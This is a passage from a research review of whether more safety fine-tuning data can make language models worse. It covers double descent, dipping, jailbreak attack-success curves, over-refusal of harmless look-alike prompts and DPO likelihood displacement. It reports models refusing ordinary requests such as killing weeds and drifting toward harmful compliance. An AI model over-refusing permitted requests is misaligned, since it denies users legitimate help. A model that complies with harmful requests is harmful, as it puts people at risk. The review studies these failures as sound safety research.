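
Min and colleagues also state a theorem that, for two overlapping bell-shaped classes with a linear loss, more data always helps against a weak adversary, eventually hurts against a strong one, and for some values of ε in between makes the loss fall, rise and fall again. The proof is wrong when the average training example is within ε of zero, because its formula gives a weight of the largest allowed size, although a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss. Correcting this error removes the temporary rise but leaves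 the permanent one. The paper's simulations of a different classifier are better evidence for the temporary rise, which appeared when ε was between 0.7 and 1.0 times the distance from zero to the class averages.

The safety counterpart would be training a model to refuse a harmful request however an attacker rewords it. If the rewordings range widely enough to overlap with harmless requests, each new safety example could make the model refuse more harmless requests. On this hypothesis, over-refusal would keep growing with the dataset even as the attack success rate fell, and narrowing the range of rewordings would fix it.

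### Data from a second source

In the examples so far, new data comes from the same distribution as the old. Developers often get more data by adding a new source. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects models that detect disease in chest X-rays. They used nine diagnostic labels and four public datasets of 100,000 to 243,000 images, treating each dataset as one hospital. For each label, they trained one model on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both models on images from both hospitals.

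They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (about 43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When they kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%, so the extra images had been offsetting some of the harm.

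Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that is unrelated to the disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one hospital's dataset and 1.3% of those in another's. A model trained on both can lower its loss by diagnosing pneumonia more readily in images from the first hospital. This improves accuracy for sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, and worsens it for the other two groups. Accuracy shifted this way in 37 of the 47 cases. The hospital is also easy to detect. Given a patch of eight by eight pixels, a network was right 73% of the time about which of the four hospitals the image came from.

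One remedy is to discard healthy patients' images from one hospital until both have the same disease rate. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but the balanced model beat the one trained on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Balancing also reduced performance in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it threw data away.

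Compton and colleagues did not measure a full learning curve, so their results don't show whether the harm would eventually go away with more data. More data in the same proportions would leave the correlation in place, though it might also help the model recognise the disease itself. Loog and Viering classify this kind of problem as dipping, because the model trains on a mixture of sources but is tested on only some of the cases in that mixture.

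Safety datasets may be especially prone to this, since the safety examples and the ordinary ones often come from different places. Suppose a vendor's writers phrase every harmful request as a short, blunt question, while the ordinary examples are long messages from real users. The model could learn to refuse short questions. It would do well on test prompts from the same vendor, but answer harmful requests in long messages and refuse short harmless questions. Buying more examples from that vendor would strengthen the pattern. The equivalent of balancing would be to add short harmless questions with helpful answers and long harmful requests with refusals. This is also a hypothesis, but a team could test it with little work by scoring the model separately on each combination of style and harmfulness.

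### How often measured curves rise

Yan and colleagues found that 11.1% of their tabular learning curves were non-monotone. They classified 7.1% of the curves as dipping and 4.4% as peaking, the older name for sample-wise double descent. Chance alone could produce up to 5%, which is enough to account for the peaking figure but somewhat below the dipping figure.

Yan and colleagues call a curve ill-behaved if it rises somewhere or if its improvements fail to diminish steadily. They found that 1.5% of the curves for decision trees were ill-behaved, compared with 5.3% for logistic regression, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel. Most of the ill-behaved curves for the sigmoid kernel dipped. Rescaling the input features to a common mean and spread largely fixed the problem for neural networks but did little for most other learners.

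The researchers used default settings throughout and left open whether tuning would remove the rises. They do not know what caused most of them. They labeled a curve as dipping if its error at the largest training size was significantly higher than at some smaller one. The error might fall again with more data, so some of the 7.1% could be temporary rises.

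## Does double descent occur when a pretrained language model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning has produced a double descent peak in a seven-billion-parameter language model, but only in an experiment that varied the number of trained weights and kept the dataset size fixed. Experiments that vary the number of examples give much weaker evidence, and the largest decline among them probably has a cause other than double descent.

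### Varying the rank of the adapter

In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) trained LoRA adapters (the small matrices that LoRA adds to a frozen model) of many ranks on 5,000 examples, 20% of which had wrong labels. A higher rank gives the adapter more weights, so as the rank rises, the model goes from being unable to fit every label to fitting all of them. The main experiment fine-tuned DeiT-Tiny, a small pretrained image classifier, on small photographs in 100 classes. Ma applied the adapters to the attention matrices in the last six layers, trained them together with a new output layer for 40 epochs, and averaged most results over five seeds.

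| Rank | Training accuracy | Test loss (nats) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output layer only) | 66.5% | 1.71 | 57.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 1.57 | 60.4% |
| 8 | 88.7% | 1.74 | 57.1% |
| 16 | 98.0% | 1.92 | 54.6% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 53.7% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.10 | 53.9% |
| 192 | 100% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| 768 | 100% | 1.95 | 57.5% |

The test loss is lowest at rank 1, rises as the adapter becomes able to fit the wrong labels, and peaks at rank 64, 0.53 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms) above the minimum. It then falls slowly. At rank 768, where the adapter has more than five times as many weights as the matrices it modifies, the loss has dropped from its peak by only 28% of the rise.

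With correct labels, the loss still rose by 0.33 nats between ranks 1 and 192, but test accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. About half of the rise in loss came from overconfidence and disappeared when Ma rescaled the model's probabilities. With noisy labels, rescaling removed only 17% of the rise.

Ma repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, which learned to sort 5,000 news articles by topic, again with 20% wrong labels. At rank 1 the test loss was 0.483 and the test accuracy was 85.8%. At rank 64 the loss rose to 0.538 and the accuracy dropped to 83.0%. By rank 448 the loss was back to 0.480, and at rank 1,792 it was 0.438, with an accuracy of 87.8%. This is full double descent, since the loss ends well below its first minimum. The training accuracy also fits the explanation. It was 81% at rank 1, about what a model would score if it ignored the wrong labels, and 100%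 at rank 64.

The rise in Qwen2.5-7B was only about a tenth as large as in DeiT-Tiny. Qwen2.5-7B was also choosing a topic through a new output layer, which is much simpler than writing a refusal. Other models behaved differently. Swin-Tiny, another image classifier, fitted 99% of its training labels even at rank 1, and its test loss rose with rank from there. The loss of GPT-2, an older language model, was lowest at rank 8 and was still rising at rank 768, the largest Ma tried.

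### Why counting weights does not locate the threshold

In the linear model, the interpolation threshold is where the number of examples equals the number of weights. By that count, DeiT-Tiny was past the threshold before it had an adapter, because its new output layer alone has 19,300 weights for 5,000 photographs. But at that point it fitted only two-thirds of the labels, because the output layer has just 193 weights per class and can use only the frozen network's features. Training accuracy passed 99% between adapter ranks 16 and 24, and the test loss peaked later, at rank 64.

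The peak also moved when the training schedule changed. After 80 epochs it was at rank 32 instead of 64. After 20 epochs the lower ranks had not yet fitted their labels, and the loss rose across all the ranks tested. Ma concludes that one has to measure the threshold, by checking how well the model fits its training data under the schedule in use.

### From rank to dataset size

The rank study is indirect evidence about adding data. A peak in error at some rank when the dataset is fixed suggests there may be a peak at some dataset size when the rank is fixed, but the extra examples also lower the error overall, which may cancel the rise.

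Ma did run one small test of dataset size, on DeiT-Tiny with the same 20% label noise. These are the test losses:

| Training images | Rank 1 | Rank 24 | Rank 64 | Rank 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.775 | 2.076 | 2.185 | 2.172 |
| 5,000 | 1.571 | 2.001 | 2.102 | 2.069 |
| 10,000 | 1.433 | 2.085 | 2.168 | 2.086 |

At rank 1, adding images always lowered the loss. At ranks 24 and 64, doubling the images from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the loss by 0.084 and 0.066, which is three to four times the typical difference between seeds. The loss also rose at rank 192, but the rise is small enough to be chance. The results for 10,000 images are averages of only two seeds.

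All these runs lasted 40 epochs, however, so doubling the images also doubled the training steps. Ma's other runs separate the two effects. Training on 5,000 images for 80 epochs takes as many steps as training on 10,000 for 40, and gave a loss of 2.351 at rank 64 and 2.269 at rank 192. With the same number of steps, the larger dataset gave a loss about 0.18 lower at both ranks. The extra images helped, but the extra training did more harm than the images did good. A team that always trains for a fixed number of epochs would still get a worse model from the larger dataset, but it could avoid this by training for fewer epochs.

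### Double descent over training steps

Some papers on fine-tuning use "double descent" for something other than an effect of dataset size. In *LoRA-GGPO*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2025) plot test loss during a single rank-8 LoRA run that trains a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a question-answering task. The loss rises, falls and rises again. They argue that the low rank causes this by limiting what the model can express, and they propose adding random disturbances to the weights during training. The plot tracks training time on one fixed dataset, so it can't show whether a larger dataset would have produced a worse model.

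A similar bump appears when models train from scratch on repeated data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained several models on the same 100 million tokens for varying numbers of epochs, and every model's loss rose at 200 epochs before falling again.

When the number of epochs is fixed, training on a larger dataset takes more steps, so a bump in a curve over training steps can also appear in the learning curve over dataset size.

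### Direct tests of dataset size

The clearest sample-wise double descent in language models appears when they are trained from scratch. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained small models on random sequences of tokens, where the only thing to learn is the sequences themselves, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. On these sequences and on ordinary web text, test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then dropped rapidly once the data exceeded it. For text, the loss began to fall at roughly 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store each sequence separately has to start using patterns the sequences share.

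Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test for fine-tuning in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Accuracy improved between 60 and 240 examples and then declined. Models trained on 1,920 examples were up to 14% less accurate than those trained on 240.

Ye and colleagues sorted the training facts by how often the pretrained model got them right, and the size of the decline depended on this. In the LLaMA-3-8B models that they examined most closely, increasing the training set from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered accuracy by 10.4 points when the pretrained model had got none of the facts right, and by 0.5 points when it had got them right between a quarter and half of the time. For the facts it had got right most often, the same increase raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

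This is probably not double descent. The models saw each example only once, which gave them little chance to memorise it. Accuracy was also close to its lowest when the researchers used all the available data, thousands of examples per category, so there was no second descent over the range they tested. They explain the decline by suggesting that longer training moved the models away from what they had learned in pretraining. To check this, they restored the 20% of weights that had changed most to their original values. The worst model regained almost ten points, and accuracy on the training questions improved as well. At an interpolation peak, restoring those weights should lower accuracy on the training questions, because the changes in the weights are what make the model fit its training data. As in Ma's test, more data also meant more steps, 240 instead of 30.

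A weaker result comes from Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?*, who trained models to answer questions using retrieved passages. On questions about research papers, Mixtral scored 4.04 out of 5 for accuracy after 500 examples and 3.28 after 1,000. A language model gave the scores, the training settings varied, and Barnett and colleagues repeated the scoring ten times but not the training. The paper also contradicts itself by reporting that the 500-example model scored more than one point below the original, which would put the original above the maximum of 5. For most other models and datasets, they saw no clear relationship between dataset size and performance.

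Larger fine-tuning datasets usually help. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 instructions and found that the larger sets generally gave better models. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports loss curves for adapters of rank 1 to 512 during a single pass over instruction and reasoning data. These curves approximate learning curves because each example is new and the learning rate stays constant. With full fine-tuning or a high rank, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters learned more slowly once they ran short of capacity, but the researchers describe no peak in their loss.

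### Where the threshold of a safety dataset would lie

The capacity measurements allow a rough estimate of how many safety examples an adapter could memorise. A rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has three million weights, according to Thinking Machines. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models store 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight, so this adapter could hold about six million bits. Suppose a safety response has 100 tokens, each fairly predictable to the pretrained model at 1.5 bits. Memorising the response then takes 150 bits, so the adapter could memorise 40,000 responses. At rank 64 it could memorise about 2.5 million. On this estimate, every realistic safety dataset is far below the threshold, so a peak is unlikely.

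Ma's results on Qwen2.5-7B show how unreliable this estimate is. With four possible topics, 5,000 labels contain at most 10,000 bits. The rank-8 adapter had about 740,000 weights, enough to store about 1.5 million bits, but it fitted only 90% of the labels after 20 epochs. The rank-64 adapter, which could store 12 million bits, fitted them all. Fitting all the labels in 20 epochs therefore took between 150 and 1,200 times the capacity they should have needed. If safety fine-tuning needed the same excess capacity, the rank-1 threshold would drop from 40,000 examples to between about 30 and 270, and the rank-64 threshold would drop to between about 2,000 and 17,000. Some of these thresholds are well within the size range of real safety datasets.

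The gap arises because capacity studies train models until they can store no more, while developers stop much sooner. Capacity is therefore an upper limit on the threshold. The actual threshold depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and which matrices the team adapts. Any ordinary examples in the mixture also count towards it.

### How likely a peak is in safety fine-tuning

There are good reasons to take the possibility seriously. Safety datasets are small, and some teams go over them many times, as Kim and Kim did with ten epochs at rank 64. Their labels can also be inconsistent, as when one writer refuses to explain lock-picking and another answers. If the two prompts differ slightly, the model can reproduce both responses only by latching on to incidental differences in wording. Label noise need not be artificial to cause a rise. When Ma used labels from human annotators,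 about 40% of which were wrong, the rise in DeiT-Tiny's loss was 0.66 nats. (If the two prompts are exactly the same, no model can fit both responses, and the best it can do is divide the probability between them.)

However, several common practices can reduce a peak. Ma chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time separately for each rank, using 1,000 correctly labelled images, and the rise shrank from 0.53 to 0.16 nats. All the selected models stopped after 3 to 12 epochs on average, before they had fitted their training data. A safety team may not have 1,000 reliable examples to spare, but it can easily train for only a few epochs. A very low rank seems to help too, since rank 1 improved at every dataset size.

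Pretraining may make double descent less likely. Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk (2022), in *Frozen Overparameterization*, fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers for 8,000 epochs on datasets of different sizes. Test error was more likely to peak during training when the dataset was fairly large and had noisy labels. With a small dataset, a network trained from scratch could show a peak where the pretrained one did not. These curves plot error against training time, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of adding data.

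A double descent peak is plausible when a team trains for many epochs on inconsistent safety examples, and unlikely after one or two passes over consistent ones. In Kim and Kim's Mistral results, harmful answers rose and then fell as examples were added, which is consistent with double descent, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

An experiment could settle this by measuring how well the model fits its training data at each dataset size. A team would start with one chat model and a pool of consistent safety examples, then make noisy copies of the pool by swapping refusals and answers in 10% or 20% of the items. It would train adapters at ranks 1, 8 and 64 on datasets that double in size from 32 to 8,192 examples, and record the training loss, the loss on held-out responses and the rate of harmful answers. It would run everything twice, once with a fixed number of epochs and once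 with a fixed number of steps.

If double descent is responsible, the peak should come at the dataset size where the training loss stops reaching nearly zero. A higher rank or longer training should move the peak to a larger dataset, more swapped labels should make it taller, and stopping early should flatten it. If the peak stays at the same number of examples whatever the rank, or disappears when the number of training steps is fixed, the cause is something else. If performance keeps getting worse at dataset sizes well beyond those the model can fit, dipping is the likelier explanation.

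## How do refusals of harmful and harmless requests change as safety examples are added?

In most published experiments, models answer fewer harmful requests as the number of safety examples grows, and much of the improvement comes from the first examples added. Refusals of harmless requests rise steeply in some models and hardly change in others, and the wording of the training responses can affect them more than the number of examples does.

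### Harmful answers

In the best-known early experiment, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests in the safety examples came from questions that hired testers had written to provoke a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores fell with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially.

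The team's method of choosing which checkpoint to test could have hidden a peak. They trained each model for four epochs, measured its loss every 50 steps on 500 validation examples drawn at random from the training set, and tested the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Only two or three of those 500 examples would have concerned safety when the mixture had 100 safety examples, and about 45 when it had 2,000. The team therefore chose roughly the best checkpoint for ordinary instructions. This works like early stopping, which can remove a double descent peak. Testing the final checkpoint instead might produce a different curve.

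Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, measured the curve in smaller steps. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and trained all its weights for two epochs on 600 to 1,800 safety examples, in steps of 200. On 2,000 harmful prompts from the same source as the training data, unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,600, and didn't rise at any size tested. But the model already handled more than 97% of the prompts safely with 600 examples, so the curve leaves out most of the improvement.

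Preference training gives similar results. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, applied DPO to four chat models that already had some safety training. They collected each model's own unsafe answers, many of them to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training), and paired each one with a safe response from another model. On topics and jailbreak styles that did not appear in training, attack success rates dropped by 10 to 30 percentage points, mostly within the first 2,000 pairs. Qwen2.5-7B instead improved at a roughly constant rate.

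The longest curve is from *When Do Model Internals Help?* by Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on up to 63,094 pairs, then tested it with a jailbreak designed to suppress refusals. They also tried a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs, each with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response.

| Pairs | Attack success, all data | Attack success, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
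| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

The curve rises only once, from 34.6% to 34.7%, which is less than the difference of about half a point between seeds at those sizes. The curve probably starts flat because of the training settings. Each training step used up to 256 pairs, so two epochs over 100 or 200 pairs took only about two steps, compared with nearly 500 for the full dataset. Two steps barely changed the rate from the original model's 34.9%, so this curve provides little evidence about small datasets.

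The difference between the two columns is much larger. The filtered pairs are part of the full dataset, so a team that started with them and added the other 57,688 pairs would have raised attack success from 0.3% to 9.9%. In the same comparison, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from zero to 12.5%. These are the clearest cases in these studies of more safety data producing a less safe model. They are not sample-wise double descent, because the extra pairs were of a different kind, and adding more pairs of the same kind helped.

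Guan and colleagues also tested methods that shift a model's internal activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. One of them, flow-based steering, had larger reversals. With unfiltered data, its attack success rate rose from 30.1% at 2,000 pairs to 35.3% at 5,000. Each figure comes from one run. In a separate experiment, the method's results had an average standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, so the rise could be due to chance.

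In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed varying amounts of safety data with about 260,000 ordinary examples. They wrote that adding more safety data made safety fluctuate, but they did not quantify the fluctuations. Their tabulated scores for Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B rose at each step on all three test sets. On the hardest set, Qwen2-7B gave safe answers to 54.5% of prompts before training, 69.9% after DPO with 20,000 safety examples and 76.6% with 60,000.

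The main exception is the temporary rise that Kim and Kim saw in three of their four models when the training responses left out the stock refusal phrase.

| Study | Models and method | Safety examples | Repeat seeds | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B; supervised, LoRA | 100–2,000, plus 20,000 ordinary | None shown | Harmfulness score falls from the first 100 | Rises to over 50% at 2,000 |
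| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, 7B–72B; DPO | Up to about 6,400 pairs; up to 100,000 for two models | None shown | Attack success rate falls, mostly by 2,000 | Jumps in both Llama models, stable in Qwen2.5-72B |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B; DPO | 20,000 and 60,000, plus 260,000 ordinary | None shown | Share of safe answers rises | Not tabulated; benchmark average falls at 60,000 |
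| Guan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B; DPO, LoRA | 100–63,094 pairs | Three at 100 and 200, one above | Attack success rate is flat to 200, then falls | Tabulated at one size only |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; supervised, all weights | 600–1,800 | None shown | Unsafe rate falls, then levels off | 11.4%–13.0%, no clear trend |
| Kim and Kim | Four models, 7B–9B; supervised, LoRA | 256–2,048, plus 1,024 ordinary | None shown | Compliance rises temporarily in three models without the stock phrase | Depends on wording |

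### Refusals of harmless requests

Bianchi and colleagues measured over-refusal with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", that resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples, and with 2,000 examples LLaMA 7B was overcautious on more than half the prompts. Its scores on three standard question-answering benchmarks stayed within half a point of the original, so a team that checked only those would have missed the problem.

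In the finer curve from Li and colleagues, over-refusal was 11.4% with 600 safety examples, 13.0% with 1,000 and 12.2% with 1,800. They tested 500 prompts, so the increase from 600 to 1,000 examples is only eight more refusals and may well be due to chance.

The same team also compared models trained on random samples of 2,400 examples from two safety datasets with models trained on the full datasets, which have 19,000 and 26,000 examples and no harmless look-alikes. In the Llama model, average over-refusal across five benchmarks went from 52% to 49% with one dataset and from 48% to 51% with the other. In Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 35% to 40% and from 35% to 37%. So eight to eleven times as much data changed average over-refusal by at most five points. Over-refusal was far higher in these runs than in the finer curve, probably because they used a learning rate ten times as high and different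 test prompts.

In the DPO experiments, the effect of adding training pairs depended heavily on the model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that refusals of harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in three of their models, but in Llama-3.1-70B they jumped after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000. Qwen2.5-72B, trained with the same learning rate and batch size, remained stable even with 100,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B held steady at first, but by 50,000 pairs it refused about 35% of a broad set of harmless prompts and 70% of a hard set. The larger datasets included requests from other sources, which may have contributed to that increase.

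Over-refusal can also account for part of a high safety score. After training on the 5,406 filtered pairs, the small Qwen model that Guan and colleagues tested had an attack success rate close to zero, but its over-refusal rose from 48% to 69%. Llama-3.1-8B also reached zero attack success under the same jailbreak, and its over-refusal fell slightly, from 11% to 9%. A model can therefore become more resistant to attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

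Tan and colleagues measured general ability instead. Qwen2-7B's average score on 12 benchmarks was 79.5% before training and 79.3% with 20,000 safety examples, but 71.0% with 60,000. Llama-3-8B had a similar drop. The averages do not separate refusals from wrong answers, so the models may have refused more, lost ability, or both.

### How over-refusal arises

Suppose that every training prompt containing the word "kill" asks for help with violence and is paired with a refusal. A model can fit these examples by learning to refuse either violent requests or any prompt containing "kill". Both rules have the same training loss, and adding more examples of the same kind does not change that. A user who asks how to kill weeds gets an answer under the first rule and a refusal under the second. The link between "kill" and refusal is a spurious correlation, like the one between hospital and disease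 in the chest X-ray models.

Kim and Kim took 256 harmful requests, each containing one of the words drug, kill, money, steal or shoot. In each version of the dataset, they added a stock refusal phrase to the roughly 51 responses for one word and left the other responses as plain explanations of the harm. They then tested the models on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

When the phrase appeared with "steal", Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless "steal" prompts fell from 64% to 52%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 68% to 40%. Llama's compliance with "kill" and "shoot" prompts did not fall. The effect was less specific for harmless "money" prompts, where Llama's compliance dropped from 60% to 42% or lower regardless of which word the phrase appeared with.

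The position of the phrase also matters. If every refusal in training begins with "I'm sorry", the first token largely determines the rest of the response. Kim and Kim found that models trained this way predicted their first token with much more certainty on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones than models trained on explanations alone. They also measured which words in a prompt influenced that token. In a manual check of 79 harmless prompts, the Llama model trained with stock phrases relied mainly on risky-looking words in 48 cases, on uninformative words in 24, and on the meaningful content in seven. The model trained on explanations relied on meaningful content in 78 cases.

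A fixed opening can cause over-refusal even if it contains no refusal. In another experiment, each explanation of harm in the training data began with "Thank you for asking!" Llama's over-refusal rate was 55% with this opening, 60% with the stock refusal and 35% with explanations that had no fixed opening. Mistral over-refused as often with the friendly opening as with the stock refusal. One model trained with the friendly opening thanked a user who had asked about a cracked pipe, warned that pipes could be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on explanations alone gave instructions for using epoxy putty. The model probably learns to associate the fixed opening with safety responses, so it continues with a warning once it has written those words.

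### Changing the wording of refusals

Kim and Kim compared three kinds of training response: a stock refusal phrase, an explanation of the harm, and the phrase followed by the explanation. These are Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rates on two benchmarks combined:

| Safety examples | Phrase only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| 512 | 68% | 29% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 33% | 64% |

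When the responses contain both the phrase and an explanation, quadrupling the number of examples raises over-refusal by four points, while removing the phrase lowers it by 25 points. Wording therefore matters more than the number of examples in that case. The number matters a great deal when the responses contain only the phrase, and over-refusal reached 82% with 2,048 such examples. When they contain only explanations, over-refusal shows no upward trend. The wording thus affects how steeply over-refusal rises as examples are added, as well as its level at a given dataset size.

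At 256 examples, leaving out the phrase reduced over-refusal by 19 to 27 points in six models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Response length does not explain the difference, because explanations cut to one sentence worked about as well as full ones.

Dropping the phrase increased compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, mainly in smaller models. Compliance rose from 2% to 6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from zero to 6% in Mistral-7B, but by no more than one percentage point in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters. On four sets of jailbreaks, the Llama and Mistral models trained only on explanations were about as safe as those trained on both the phrase and the explanations.

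Smaller changes to the wording also reduce over-refusal. Moving the phrase to the end of the response reduced Llama's over-refusal from 60% to 44%, and using 15 different phrases at the start reduced it to 45%. Explanations that named the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", led to 25% over-refusal, compared with 37% for explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior". But the specific explanations raised harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 5%.

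The wording of the requests also matters. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the models trained on instructions. A team that only adds more questions may therefore end up with a model that still follows harmful instructions, when adding a few instructions to the training data would have prevented this.

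### Adding harmless examples

Models also over-refuse because every risky-looking prompt in the training set is harmful, and changing the wording doesn't fix that. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models were overcautious because the training data had too few harmless prompts that look risky. Li and colleagues added such prompts, paired with helpful responses. With 1,200 safety examples, adding 600 of these prompts cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 4.0%, and adding 1,200 cut it to 1.4%. The unsafe rate rose from 0.85% to 1.45% with 600 added prompts, but was 1.10% with 1,200.

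Those test prompts came from the same process that generated the look-alikes, which probably flatters the result. On independent benchmarks the benefit was smaller but still large. The three datasets below each had 2,400 examples, and the results are averages for the Llama model:

| Training data | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half safety examples, half look-alikes | 4.4% | 27.7% |
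| Look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Harmless data can make a model comply with more harmful requests if it trains the model to switch from refusing to complying. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests with unsafe ones. However, they used DPO on models that already had safety training, whereas Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a model that had none.

### Peaks that these experiments could miss

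A temporary rise is easy to miss when the dataset sizes tested are far apart. For example, testing the linear model with 100 features at only 50 and 200 examples would miss its peak. Bianchi and colleagues tripled the number of safety examples between their first two sizes, and Guan and colleagues at least doubled theirs at nearly every step.

Large amounts of ordinary data can also prevent a peak, because ordinary examples count towards the interpolation threshold too. Going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples increased the total number of examples in the 2023 experiment by only 9%, from 20,100 to 22,000. If the model started far from its threshold, the added examples would not have brought it close. The same applies to Tan and colleagues' mixtures, which had 260,000 ordinary examples.

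Guan et al. and Li et al. avoided this problem by training on safety data alone, but they trained for only two epochs, when a peak is unlikely. Kim and Kim trained for ten epochs, and their total grew from 1,280 examples to 3,072. Theirs is also the supervised study in which harmful answers rose temporarily. The rise may be such a peak, but they did only one run at each size, so it could also be chance.

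None of these curves covers fewer than 100 safety examples. A team patching a single failure might work in that range, and a rank-1 adapter might reach its interpolation threshold there. Refusals can change quickly with so few examples, since researchers have reported restoring lost refusals with just one. Much of the rise in over-refusal may also happen before these curves begin. With stock phrases and explanations, Llama-3.1-8B already refused 60% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones at 256 examples, the smallest size tested, and only 64% at 1,024.

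## Can training a model to prefer refusals make it refuse less?

Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less if both responses in most of the preference pairs are refusals. DPO then makes one refusal more likely relative to the other, but the total probability of refusing may fall. DPO improved safety steadily in the studies described above, so the question is which pairs cause the harm and whether adding more of them makes it worse.

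### What the DPO loss rewards

Take a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. The margin is m = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), where π is the probability that the model gives to a response. Let m₀ be the margin in a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before DPO. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(β(m − m₀)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where β is a positive constant, often 0.1. The loss shrinks as the margin grows, and it doesn't depend on the two probabilities in any other way. Both can fall, as long as the dispreferred response falls faster.

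Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in only three ways, and a team trains it to prefer a polite refusal to a blunt one. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Blunt refusal (dispreferred) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Compliance | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Margin | 0.54 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
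| Total refusal | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The loss is the same in both outcomes because neither response in the pair is compliant. In outcome A, the model has learned the preference but now complies with most harmful requests.

Training can produce outcome A because the two refusals share the same weights. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of log π(y⁺|x) and log π(y⁻|x) with respect to the weights. A small training step changes log π(y⁺|x) in proportion to g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻, and log π(y⁻|x) in proportion to g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻. If g⁺ is (1, 0) and g⁻ is (2, 1), the changes are −1 and −3. Lowering the probability of the blunt refusal also lowers that of the polite one, but the margin still grows by 2.

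### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though training has reduced the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

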